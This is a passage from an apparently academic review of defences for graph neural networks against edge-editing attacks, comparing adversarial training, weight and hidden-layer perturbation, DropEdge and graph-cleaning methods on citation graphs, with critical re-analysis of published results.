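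To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with each method alone, and with both. They then attacked each version with projected gradient descent. Self-training alone produced most of the gain in robust accuracy, and adding adversarial training helped only slightly. Adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust than normal training did. They found the same pattern with other networks, at a training budget of 5% instead of 10%, and on Citeseer.

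They also tested an extreme case of memorisation by training a more flexible network, GPRGNN, with a budget equal to 100% of the edges. On Cora it reached 82.0% accuracy on the clean graph and at least 80.6% under each of four attacks that made as many edits as there were edges. On Cora-ML its accuracy stayed at 81.8% under DICE at every rate up to 100%. The network had come to behave like one that ignores edges and remembers a label for each set of features, so its apparently complete defence against DICE came from memorisation.

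### A network that can rely less on its edges

GPRGNN dates from 2021. Gosch and colleagues chose it because adversarial training can change how it uses its neighbours, whereas a GCN's neighbour weights are fixed. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's own features into a row of the matrix $H$. GPRGNN then computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^{k}H\Big),\qquad \hat A=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

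The matrix $\hat A$ is the one a GCN uses, and the term with $\hat A^k$ brings in information from up to $k$ steps away. The softmax turns the result into class probabilities. The coefficients $\gamma_k$ are learned, and the experiments use $K=10$. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the network ignores the edges. If only $\gamma_1$ is nonzero, it averages over neighbours once, like a single GCN layer.

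In the four-paper graph, adding the edge 1–4 lowered paper 1's value from 0.955 to 0.500 under one round of GCN averaging. With GPRGNN coefficients $\gamma_0=0.6$ and $\gamma_1=0.4$, the value falls only from 0.982 to 0.800. GPRGNN can rely less on edges in general, but it applies the same coefficients to every node, so unlike attention it cannot give one suspicious neighbour a low weight.

With PR-BCD as the training attack, the learned coefficients $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ dominated, $\gamma_4$ played a smaller part, and the odd coefficients were close to zero. Even powers of $\hat A$ partly return a node's own information to it, since a two-step path can go to a neighbour and back. Adversarial training had therefore led the network to largely suppress information from a node's neighbours. On a small graph of friendships in a karate club, the network learned to ignore the edges almost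 completely. Such a network is safe from edge edits, but it loses most of the benefit of having a graph, much like the over-robust networks described earlier.

### Limiting the edits at each node

Gosch and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the training attack. The attack has an edit budget for the whole graph but no limit per node, so it can replace entire neighbourhoods, and the network learns to ignore edges.

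They illustrate the problem with Cora-ML, where they say a 5% budget allows 798 edits while the average node has 5.68 neighbours and most nodes have fewer than three. But 798 is 5% of the edges only if each edge is counted twice. The graph has about 2,810 nodes, so the degrees add up to about 15,960, which is twice the number of edges. Counting each edge once, a 5% budget allows about 399 edits, still enough to delete every edge of 133 nodes with three neighbours each.

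LR-BCD, short for locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent, works like PR-BCD but adds a budget for each node to the budget for the whole graph. After each gradient step, it goes through the candidate edits from highest to lowest value and accepts an edit only if the graph and both end nodes have budget left. A node with $d$ neighbours gets a budget of $d/2$ edits, rounded down, or $d/4$ on ogbn-arxiv.

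Under this rule, a node with five neighbours can take part in two edits and a node with one neighbour in none. As shown in the theory section, a single added edge can reduce accuracy on one-neighbour nodes to chance. LR-BCD therefore cannot directly edit the nodes that are easiest to attack, and can affect them only through edits further out in the graph. Part of the higher accuracy under LR-BCD thus comes from the rule rather than the network. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for setting the limit, and leave it to experts in each application.

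With GPRGNN, training against LR-BCD preserved more of the graph's influence. The learned coefficients kept the general shape that ordinary training produces.

### Results on unseen nodes

For the inductive tests, Gosch and colleagues held back 10% of the nodes until after training. They labelled 20 nodes per class for training and 20 for validation, and used the rest as unlabelled training nodes. Self-training is legitimate here because it uses no test nodes. The training attack had a budget of 20%, and the test attacks used the gradients of the trained network. All results are averages over three random splits.

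The test budget is a percentage of half the summed degrees of the target nodes, not of all edges in the graph. If the targets are the test nodes, a 10% attack on Cora-ML makes about 80 edits, or 1% of the graph's edges. DICE with a budget of 10% of all edges would make about 800 edits, spread over all nodes.

The next table gives accuracy on Citeseer in percent. The test attack is PR-BCD at 25%, and adversarial training also uses PR-BCD. APPNP has the same structure as GPRGNN but fixed coefficients. ChebNetII also learns its coefficients but uses a different family of polynomials. "Both" means adversarial training combined with self-training.

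| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, both | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, self-training only | Attacked, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 | 45.5 | 43.8 |
| APPNP | 72.2 | 71.8 | 40.2 | 43.9 | 44.5 |
| GAT | 68.4 | 73.1 | 35.7 | 48.0 | 59.8 |
| ChebNetII | 73.1 | 75.4 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 57.8 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 72.6 | 45.9 | 57.6 | 64.3 |

Adversarial training adds between 7 and 12 points over self-training for the three networks that can learn how to use their neighbours, but essentially nothing for the GCN and APPNP, whose neighbour weights are fixed. Self-training still accounts for 11.7 of GPRGNN's 18.4-point gain. With only three splits, the standard errors for GAT and GPRGNN are around five points, so the smaller gaps could be chance.

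On other graphs, GPRGNN's gains vary widely. At the same 25% rate, adversarial training raised its accuracy from 42.7% to 68.8% on PubMed, but only from 50.0% to 54.1% on WikiCS. When both training and testing used LR-BCD, the gain on WikiCS was larger, from 49.7% to 62.8%. The 68.8% on PubMed is still slightly below the 71.4% that Veličković and colleagues reached with a network that used no edges and the same number of labels. A defender who expected attacks this strong on PubMed might do just as well by discarding the graph. On Cora, the adversarially trained GPRGNN kept 66.3%, well above the 55.1% of the features-only network, though that network did not use self-training.

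### GAT under attacks aimed at GAT

These experiments also compare GCN and GAT more fairly than the earlier ones, because each attack uses the gradients of the network it targets. Gosch and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained GAT is no more robust than a GCN, but their results under PR-BCD suggest that it is, with 59.8% for GAT and 43.8% for the GCN on Citeseer.

PR-BCD may overstate GAT's robustness, however. It leaves an ordinary GAT on Citeseer with 35.7% accuracy, while LR-BCD leaves it with 29.4%, even though PR-BCD can make every set of edits that LR-BCD can. PR-BCD therefore misses stronger attacks within its own budget. For a more careful comparison, the table gives the lower of the two accuracies for each network under a 25% attack, with PR-BCD as the training attack and self-training included in the last two columns.

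| Graph | GCN, ordinary | GAT, ordinary | GCN, adversarial | GAT, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 44.1 | 36.2 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| Citeseer | 38.0 | 29.4 | 43.8 | 55.6 |
| Cora-ML | 38.0 | 27.1 | 44.7 | 51.0 |
| PubMed | 39.3 | 38.0 | 44.6 | 48.3 |

On all four graphs, GAT is the weaker network after ordinary training and the stronger one after adversarial training. A plausible reason is that an attacker with GAT's gradients can pick new neighbours that will receive high attention. Adversarial training then fits the attention scores to examples of such attacks, which ordinary training lacks. These results cover only a small GAT with one attention mechanism per layer, and a better attack might narrow its lead.

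### A large graph without self-training

Every training node in ogbn-arxiv has a label, so self-training does not apply and any gain must come from adversarial training. GPRGNN gained little. Training it against LR-BCD at 5% lowered its clean accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9%. Its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 53.5% under a 10% LR-BCD attack but fell from 50.3% to 48.4% under a 10% PR-BCD attack.

APPNP benefited more. Its accuracy under the two attacks rose from 48.4% to 54.0% and from 46.9% to 50.4%, while its accuracy on the clean graph fell by 2.4 points. The pattern was the reverse on the small graphs, where APPNP gained almost nothing beyond self-training. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the different structure of this large graph explains why fixed coefficients can be an advantage under heavier attacks.

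When GPRGNN was trained with a budget of 10%, the attacker reportedly needed twice as many edits as before to push the model's accuracy below that of a features-only network.

### DICE and other attacks not used in training

Gosch and colleagues ran one inductive test with DICE, on Citeseer. They trained GPRGNN against PR-BCD, so the model never trained on DICE edits. The table gives accuracy in percent, with projected gradient descent (PGD) for comparison.

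| Network | Clean | DICE 10% | DICE 25% | PGD 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 73.4 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 74.1 | 73.8 | 70.9 | 57.6 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 64.8 |

The adversarially trained GPRGNN loses 0.6 points to DICE at 25%, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary GPRGNN and 4.6 for the GCN. Its protection against a gradient attack therefore extended to random cross-class edits. But even the GCN loses little to DICE, so the attack is a weak test of a defence. Some of the 2.2-point advantage over the ordinary GPRGNN may also come from self-training, whose effect the comparison does not isolate.

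There is no comparable DICE result for an adversarially trained GCN or GAT. Xu and colleagues ran DICE only on their undefended GCN, where it raised the error rate on Cora from 18.2% to 18.9% at a 5% perturbation rate. The closest evidence is in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which compares several ways of perturbing a network during training. On Citeseer and Chameleon, the random perturbation methods helped both GCN and GAT when the test graph contained up to 30% extra random edges. On a graph with many classes, random additions resemble DICE's additions, but no edges were deleted in this test.

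Training against one gradient attack also gives some protection against others. Xu and colleagues' GCN, trained with one loss function, also resisted an attack that used another and a greedy attack that picks edges one at a time. For GPRGNN on Citeseer, Gosch and colleagues found that training with each attack protected best against that same attack. At a 25% rate, accuracy after LR-BCD training was 70.1% under LR-BCD and 60.9% under PR-BCD, compared with 68.5% and 64.3% after PR-BCD training.

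That rule does not hold on the other citation graphs, Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed, where training against PR-BCD gave higher accuracy under both attacks than training against LR-BCD. On PubMed, for example, accuracy under LR-BCD was 76.3% after PR-BCD training and 74.7% after LR-BCD training. Limiting edits per node can keep a network from discarding its edges, but on these graphs it did not make the network more robust, even to an attack that stayed within the limits.

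### Two more recent designs

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, apply the idea to a setting with a realistic attacker. Their graphs represent network endpoints as nodes and recorded traffic flows as edges, and the graph neural network classifies each edge as benign or malicious. An intruder who controls a machine can open harmless connections to other machines, which hides the malicious edges among benign ones. The intruder cannot delete anyone else's traffic, and so matches the outsider described at the start.

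Training starts with a 100-epoch warm-up on clean traffic, followed by 100 epochs that include altered copies of benign flows. Each copy keeps the original flow's traffic statistics but gets new endpoints from the least connected nodes. The number of copies grows every 20 epochs. Because the copies are made without attacking the current model, the method is closer to data augmentation than to the min-max loop and needs much less computation.

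Detection improved most for the Menti botnet. Its detection rate under added benign traffic, averaged over several attack strengths, rose from 0.027 to 0.926. Detection of other threats improved less, and no hardened detector was perfect. Performance on clean data hardly changed. On the botnet data, the mean F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.959 to 0.962. For the Virut botnet, though, the share of alarms that were false rose from 2.1% to 5.3%. Galli and colleagues do not compare their choice of endpoints with a random choice, so it's unclear how much choosing poorly connected nodes helps.

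Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSynGNN*, train a second network to propose the edits. This generator assigns each candidate pair of nodes a flip probability $P_{ij}$, while a third network, the discriminator, penalises unrealistic changes. The classifier, a graph transformer, trains on the softened graph

$$\tilde A'_{ij}=A_{ij}(1-P_{ij})+(1-A_{ij})P_{ij}.$$

AdvSynGNN reached 75.5% accuracy on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 71.7% for a GCN. Removing its generator and discriminator lowered accuracy to 73.7% on ogbn-arxiv, and from 81.2% to 78.3% on WikiCS. The robustness test used only random edits on ogbn-proteins, a graph of protein associations. Removing 5% of edges and adding another 5% lowered AdvSynGNN's area under the ROC curve by 2.1%, compared with 8.0% for a GCN. Fu and colleagues did not test DICE or any gradient attack.

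The generator may also not have learned to find harmful edits. Fu and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.69 to 0.73 for its flip probabilities and treat the high value as a sign of diversity. The entropy of a yes-or-no choice cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx0.693$, which it reaches at a probability of one half. The upper part of the reported range is therefore impossible, and the lower part implies that most flip probabilities were close to one half. If $P_{ij}=0.5$, the formula gives $\tilde A'_{ij}=0.5$ whether or not the edge exists. Such noise may have helped the classifier, but the result is weak evidence about training against a capable attacker.

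### Cost in time and clean accuracy

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every weight update requires a new attack. Xu and colleagues needed 1,000 rounds with 20 attack steps each, or about 21,000 gradient calculations, compared with 200 for ordinary training. Gosch and colleagues also used 20 attack steps per round, and they attacked the validation nodes as well to decide when to stop training.

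Attacks that work on blocks of node pairs keep memory use manageable. On ogbn-arxiv, training GPRGNN against LR-BCD used less than 20 gigabytes of memory and took about ten seconds per round, so the maximum of 3,000 rounds would take a little over eight hours. Xu and colleagues' method, which stores a value for every pair of nodes, would need several terabytes. AdvSynGNN took 210 seconds per epoch on ogbn-proteins.

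Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy only slightly. GPRGNN lost at most about two points on the citation graphs and gained almost two on PubMed. The largest drop was 7.7 points, for ChebNetII on Cora after training against LR-BCD. Its standard error was 9.6 points across three splits, which suggests that training failed on at least one of them.

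## Experiments with perturbed weights, initialisation and random noise

Several methods avoid the extra computation of adversarial training by not attacking the edges during training. They make small changes to the weights, the hidden representations or the set of edges, or start training from smaller weights. The hope is that a network that tolerates these changes will also tolerate an attacker's edits.

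### Training for flat minima

Two sets of weights can fit the training nodes equally well and still differ in how fast the loss rises when the weights shift a little. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low around it, and in image models flat minima tend to go with better accuracy on new data. Adversarial weight perturbation looks for them by minimising the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

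$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal L_{train}(\theta+\delta).$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, but the inner maximum runs over changes to the weights instead of changes to the graph.

Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, found that perturbing the weights of every layer in a GCN with a large $\rho$ can make the output scores so large that one class gets almost all the probability. The gradient then nearly vanishes and the network stops learning. On Cora, accuracy was 84.2% at $\rho=0.1$, 41.2% at $\rho=0.5$ and 29.2% at $\rho=1$.

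Their remedy, weighted truncated adversarial weight perturbation (WT-AWP), perturbs only the first layer and keeps the ordinary loss in the mix. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient $\nabla\mathcal L_{train}(\theta)$.
2. Take its first-layer part as the perturbation $\delta$, and shorten it to $\rho\|W^{(1)}\|$ if it is longer than that.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights $\theta+\delta$.
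4. Update the weights with a mixture of the two gradients, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\big[\lambda\,\nabla\mathcal L_{train}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla\mathcal L_{train}(\theta)\big].$$

This takes two gradient calculations per step, or about 400 over 200 epochs, compared with about 21,000 for Xu and colleagues' adversarial training.

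It isn't obvious that tolerance to changed weights should help against changed edges. A GCN layer computes the product $\hat AHW$, where $\hat A$ mixes the features of neighbouring nodes, $H$ holds those features and $W$ holds the weights. An edge edit changes this product by $(\Delta\hat A)HW$, while a weight perturbation changes it by $\hat AH(\Delta W)$. The weight change applies to every node, but an edge edit affects only the nodes near it, so in general no weight change can reproduce its effect.

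Wu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They measured how steeply the loss responds to small changes in the adjacency matrix and the features, and in 37 of 40 comparisons the network trained with WT-AWP had both a smaller gradient and higher accuracy. But they measured the gradient around inputs with added noise of standard deviation 0.0005, whereas adding an edge changes an entry of the matrix by 1.

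### A higher start or a smaller fall?

In an unusually thorough test of DICE, Wu and colleagues edited 5% of the edges before training and ran each model 200 times, with 10 initialisations on each of 20 random splits. On Cora, accuracy fell from 83.73% to 82.60% for an ordinary GCN and from 84.66% to 83.87% for a GCN trained with WT-AWP.

WT-AWP is therefore 1.27 points ahead under attack, but it was already 0.93 points ahead on the clean graph. Only the remaining 0.34 points come from losing less to DICE. The same split works for any defence. Let $c$ be clean accuracy and $a$ accuracy under attack, with $D$ for the defended network and $B$ for the baseline:

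$$a_D-a_B=\underbrace{(c_D-c_B)}_{\text{higher start}}+\underbrace{(c_B-a_B)-(c_D-a_D)}_{\text{smaller fall}}.$$

The table does this for all three poisoning attacks, each at a 5% rate. All figures are in percentage points, and PGD stands for projected gradient descent.

| Attack | Graph | Lost by GCN | Lost with WT-AWP | Lead under attack | Higher start | Smaller fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
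| DICE | Cora | 1.13 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| DICE | Citeseer | 1.14 | 0.33 | 1.79 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| DICE | Polblogs | 4.93 | 4.89 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| PGD | Cora | 2.47 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| PGD | Citeseer | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| PGD | Polblogs | 9.88 | 9.47 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Metattack | Cora | 5.12 | 5.61 | 0.44 | 0.93 | −0.49 |
| Metattack | Citeseer | 3.83 | 3.51 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
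| Metattack | Polblogs | 15.32 | 14.48 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

Under DICE, the network trained with WT-AWP is more accurate than the ordinary one on Cora and Citeseer, but most of its lead on Cora and just over half of it on Citeseer existed before the attack. On Polblogs, where DICE does the most damage, WT-AWP makes almost no difference. Under Metattack on Cora, the network trained with WT-AWP loses more accuracy than the ordinary one and stays ahead only because it was more accurate before the attack.

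The smallest entries in the last column are not reliable. The paper's significance tests compare accuracies, not falls in accuracy. The paper also lists the same clean accuracies for WT-AWP in the DICE test and the gradient-attack tests, although $\lambda$ on Cora was 0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other. A separate test of these settings on Cora suggests an error of only about 0.07 points, which is still more than the whole effect on Polblogs.

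If WT-AWP slowed the fall in accuracy, its lead over the ordinary GCN should grow as the attacker makes more edits. Comparing two perturbation rates tests this without relying on clean accuracy. In an evasion test with DICE, raising the rate from 5% to 10% lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy by 0.96 points on Cora, 0.68 on Citeseer and 3.80 on Polblogs. With WT-AWP, the losses were 1.08, 0.70 and 3.75 points. WT-AWP raised accuracy at both rates, but it did not slow the decline between them.

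For GAT, Wu and colleagues report only clean accuracy, which WT-AWP raised by about one point on Cora and Citeseer. This gain may not carry over to other graphs. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* reports that the method raised a GCN's accuracy by 0.7 points on Cora but lowered it by 1.1 on PubMed and by 17.4 on Chameleon, a graph with low homophily.

### Initial weights and training length

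*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* ties robustness to the size of the initial weights and the number of training epochs $t$. The argument has three steps:

1. Assume that the gradient at weights $W$ is never longer than $s\|W-W_*\|$, where $W_*$ is the minimum that training approaches and $s$ is a constant.
2. One step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives $\|W_t\|\le(1+\eta s)\|W_{t-1}\|+\eta s\|W_*\|$. If $\eta s\le1$, repeating this gives $\|W_t\|\le2^t\|W_0\|+2^{t+1}\|W_*\|$.
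3. Insert this into an existing bound on how far an edge attack can move the output of a GCN with given weights.

For $T$ layers and an attack of size $\epsilon$, the output moves by at most

$$\gamma=\epsilon\,\|X\|\,P\,(1+TP),\qquad P=\prod_{i=1}^{T}\Big(2^{t}\|W_0^{(i)}\|+2^{t+1}\|W_*^{(i)}\|\Big).$$

Smaller initial weights and fewer epochs make the bound smaller. But the experiments use 300 epochs, which makes the bound's $2^t$ factor about $10^{90}$, too large for the bound to rule out anything in practice. The paper notes that $(1+\eta s)^t$ can replace $2^t$, and that this is roughly $1+t\eta s$ when the learning rate is small. The approximation holds only while $t\eta s$ is well below one. With $\eta s=0.01$ and 300 epochs, the true factor is about 20, but the approximation gives 4.

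The bound's growth with $t$ is also an artifact of the proof. If training converges to $W_*$, the size of the weights settles at $\|W_*\|$ however long training continues, so the bound can't show that longer training makes a network fragile.

The experiments are better evidence. On Cora and Citeseer, clean accuracy rose during training and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack rose to a peak and then declined. A defender could stop training near the peak and lose little clean accuracy, but finding the peak requires running an attack on validation nodes.

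Larger initial weights also led to larger falls in accuracy under Metattack and projected gradient descent at perturbation rates of 10% to 40%. At some of the higher rates, the choice of variance for Gaussian initial weights changed the fall by 5 to 15 points. The paper measures the fall as clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy, so higher clean accuracy cannot explain this difference. Uniform and orthogonal initial weights gave the same pattern. The paper gives only curves for the tests with random edits and with its own "DICE", which isn't the usual heuristic.

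It is less clear that a defender would gain anything over the usual settings. In the tests with DICE and random edits, the Gaussian parameter runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The common Glorot rule sets the standard deviation to $\sqrt{2/(n_{in}+n_{out})}$, which is about 0.04 for this network's first layer on Cora (1,433 inputs and 16 outputs). The first layer of an ordinary GCN thus starts with smaller weights than any setting in that range would give, and the experiments may mostly show the harm done by unusually large weights. The largest gap in the paper, about 60 points between the best and worst initialisation, comes from an ordinary neural network that classifies handwritten digits.

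A related method in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* keeps the weight matrices orthonormal throughout training, but it is designed to defend against attacks on node features.

### Noise in the hidden layers

Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, add Gaussian noise to a hidden layer. For a two-layer GCN with noise of scale $\beta$, they derive the bound

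$$\gamma=\frac{2\big(\|W^{(2)}\|\,\|W^{(1)}\|\,\|X\|\,\epsilon\big)^2}{\beta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell the noisy output on the clean graph from the noisy output on the edited one. Doubling $\beta$ halves the bound, partly because heavy noise makes any two outputs hard to tell apart, including a right one and a wrong one. A small bound is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

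The method adds almost no computation beyond drawing random numbers. Under DICE at 5%, the accuracy of the noisy GCN fell from 83.2% to 82.5% on Cora, from 71.9% to 70.8% on Citeseer and from 95.2% to 90.3% on Polblogs. Ennadir and colleagues compare it with four other defences in these tests, but not with an undefended GCN, so their figures don't show how much of any advantage over that model comes from higher starting accuracy and how much from a smaller fall under attack.

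The undefended GCN of Wu and colleagues is a rough substitute, although the two groups used different data splits. On Polblogs, it lost 4.9 points under DICE and 15.3 under Metattack at the same rate, while the noisy GCN lost 4.9 and 15.5, so noise seems to have given no protection on that dataset. On Cora, the noisy GCN lost 0.7 points under DICE and 2.0 under Metattack, compared with 1.1 and 5.1 for the undefended GCN.

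*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* proposes a similar method called PerturbEmbedding, which adds a perturbation $\Delta_H$ to a layer's output $H$ during training. The perturbation is either random noise of limited size or the output of a second network trained to raise the loss. For GCN and GAT, the method perturbs only the first layer's output.

The argument for perturbing the node representations $H$ directly is that every other perturbation changes $H$ anyway. With a single layer $H=AXW$, changed edges add $\Delta_AXW$, changed features add $A\Delta_XW$ and changed weights add $AX\Delta_W$. The paper therefore calls the other methods special cases of its own. The algebra is correct, but random noise rarely resembles the change an attacker makes. Cross-class edges push a node's representation towards another class, whereas noise with no preferred direction in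 a 64-unit layer has, on average, only 1/64 of its squared length along any one direction.

Random noise raised the GCN's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 88.1% on Cora and from 76.7% to 78.0% on Citeseer. GAT gained 0.4 and 1.6 points, respectively. Each figure is an average of only five runs, with standard deviations mostly between 0.4 and 1.7 points. Random noise outperformed the trained perturbations in 11 of 21 combinations of network and dataset and did worse in the other 10, so the extra network brought no clear benefit.

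Random perturbations also improved the accuracy of both GCN and GAT in the earlier test with randomly added edges. The paper shows these accuracies only in charts, as it does for Metattack and projected gradient descent at 5%, so it is hard to judge how much of the improvement was already present on the clean graph.

### Dropping edges at random

DropEdge perturbs the graph itself. At each training step it multiplies the adjacency matrix, entry by entry, by a random mask $M$ of zeros and ones:

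$$\tilde A=M\odot A.$$

The network trains on a graph with some edges randomly removed, then predicts on the full graph. *ADEdgeDrop* (2024) uses a trained predictor instead of a random mask to choose which edges to drop.

Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Buffer*, examined why DropEdge brings so little benefit. Let $P$ be the true class probabilities of a node, $Q(G)$ the network's prediction on the full graph and $Q(\tilde G)$ its prediction on the thinned one. If $Q(G)$ is close to $P$, the training loss is approximately

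$$D_{KL}\big(P\,\|\,Q(G)\big)+D_{KL}\big(Q(G)\,\|\,Q(\tilde G)\big).$$

The first term measures how wrong the network is on the full graph, and the second measures how much its prediction changes when edges are removed. In a test on PubMed, DropEdge reduced the second term but increased the first, and accuracy hardly changed.

Lee and colleagues trace this to the way a GCN layer works. For two versions of a graph with $n$ nodes, they bound the difference between the layer's outputs by

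$$\|H_1^{(l)}-H_2^{(l)}\|\le C\,\|H_1^{(l-1)}-H_2^{(l-1)}\|+C\,n\,\|\hat A_1-\hat A_2\|,$$

where $C$ grows with the size of the layer's weights. In a network that ignores edges, the last term is absent, so identical inputs give identical outputs. In a GCN the outputs can differ even if the inputs are the same. Training can reduce $C$ by shrinking the weights, but this also weakens the signal that separates the classes.

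They tested no attacks, but they report accuracy separately for the third of nodes with the lowest share of same-class neighbours. These nodes are a natural stand-in for the nodes that DICE affects.

| Graph | All nodes, GCN | All nodes, DropEdge | Most mixed third, GCN | Most mixed third, DropEdge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.4 | 83.3 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Citeseer | 72.5 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
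| PubMed | 86.5 | 86.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| WikiCS | 80.3 | 80.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.8 | 71.7 | 32.5 | 31.7 |

DropEdge doesn't help these nodes on any of the five graphs. It works better with a small extra block that Lee and colleagues attach to each layer of a trained GCN. They freeze the original weights and train only the block with DropEdge, so that it learns to compensate for missing edges. This raises accuracy on the most mixed third of PubMed nodes from 67.3% to 70.8%, but a network that ignores the edges reaches 73.2% on them.

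### Why random edges are an easier test

Random deletions leave homophily unchanged on average, so a node's remaining neighbours are a noisier sample but still indicate the right class. DICE lowers homophily, which can make the neighbours indicate the wrong class.

In the two-class model from the theory section, suppose a node has ten neighbours, eight of them from its own class, and $\mu=\sigma$. Averaging its neighbours gives the right class 97.1% of the time. Removing two edges at random lowers this to 94.5% on average. If DICE instead makes two edits, deleting one same-class edge and adding one cross-class edge, accuracy falls to 89.7%. DropEdge trains a network only on random removals, which are the milder change.

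When a graph has many classes, random edge additions resemble the ones DICE makes. Citeseer has six classes, so the gains from PerturbEmbedding on that graph should partly carry over to DICE's additions. Neither kind of random edit prepares a network for an attacker who uses gradients to pick the most harmful node pairs.

### The methods side by side

The table gives results for GCNs on Cora, with the undefended network's result from the same paper in brackets where available. The clean accuracies are not comparable between rows because PerturbEmbedding used 60% of the nodes for training, while WT-AWP and DropEdge used only 10%.

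| Method | What it perturbs | Extra cost | Attack and rate tested | Clean accuracy, % | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT-AWP | First-layer weights | A second gradient per step | DICE, 5% | 84.7 (83.7) | 0.8 (1.1) |
| Small initial weights | Starting point of training | None | Metattack and PGD, 10–40% | Chart only | Chart only |
| Noisy GCN | Hidden layer | Random draws | DICE, 5% | 83.2 | 0.7 |
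| PerturbEmbedding, random | First-layer output | Random draws | Metattack and PGD, 5% | 88.1 (87.3) | Chart only |
| DropEdge | Edges, by deletion | A random mask per step | None | 83.3 (83.4) | Not tested |

WT-AWP is the only method here whose published DICE results include an undefended network tested under the same conditions. Its smaller drop in accuracy on Cora amounts to about seven test papers out of roughly 2,000. The noisy GCN lost about as little, but it has no baseline of its own, so its small loss could reflect how weak DICE is on Cora at a rate of 5%.

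## Experiments with graph cleaning and altered aggregation

The methods in the previous section leave suspicious edges in the graph and rely on the network to tolerate them. Other defences try to find these edges and either remove them or give them less weight when the network combines information from neighbouring nodes. These defences are the usual alternatives to robust training, and most of them address poisoning attacks.

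### Comparing the two ends of an edge

GCN-Jaccard removes edges between nodes that have too little in common. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, observed that attacks tend to connect a target to nodes with different features. For two documents $u$ and $v$, let $M_{11}$ be the number of words that appear in both, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ the numbers that appear in only one. The Jaccard similarity is

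$$J_{u,v}=\frac{M_{11}}{M_{10}+M_{01}+M_{11}}.$$

The defence goes through the edges once, deletes those with very low similarity and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. In one test on Cora-ML, the Nettack attack targeted a paper with three neighbours. It deleted the link to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target. A Jaccard filter would remove both added links, but it can't restore the deleted one.

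The similarity of the genuine neighbour was also low, so the threshold has to be close to zero. Two papers with 20 words each that share one common word score 1/39, or 0.026, whatever their topics. A filter that removes only pairs with no shared words would keep an edge between them. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) examined the edges used in successful attacks on this filter and concluded that the Jaccard coefficient is unsuited to finding cross-class edges. The method also needs node features, as *DefenseVGAE* (2020) points out, so it cannot run on Polblogs.

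GNNGuard makes its comparison inside the network, at every layer. It measures how similar each node's representation is to those of its neighbours, turns the similarities into weights and prunes the edges with low weights. It then mixes the new weight $\hat\alpha^k_{uv}$ with the weight from the previous layer:

$$\omega^k_{uv}=\beta\,\omega^{k-1}_{uv}+(1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha^k_{uv},$$

where the network learns $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. If an edge had a weight of 0.4 in one layer and the next layer prunes it, $\beta=0.5$ leaves it with a weight of 0.2. *GNNGuard* (2020) includes this memory because pruning many edges at once can destabilise training.

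RGCN, short for robust GCN, represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector. According to *I-GCN* (2020), the reasoning is that nodes badly affected by an attack should have higher variances, so RGCN gives them less attention. It's not obvious that this should help against DICE, because the neighbour DICE adds is usually an ordinary paper on another topic, and its representation need not have a high variance.

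### Rebuilding the graph

GCN-SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of patterns, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures its strength, and the defence keeps only the $r$ strongest:

$$A\approx\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}.$$

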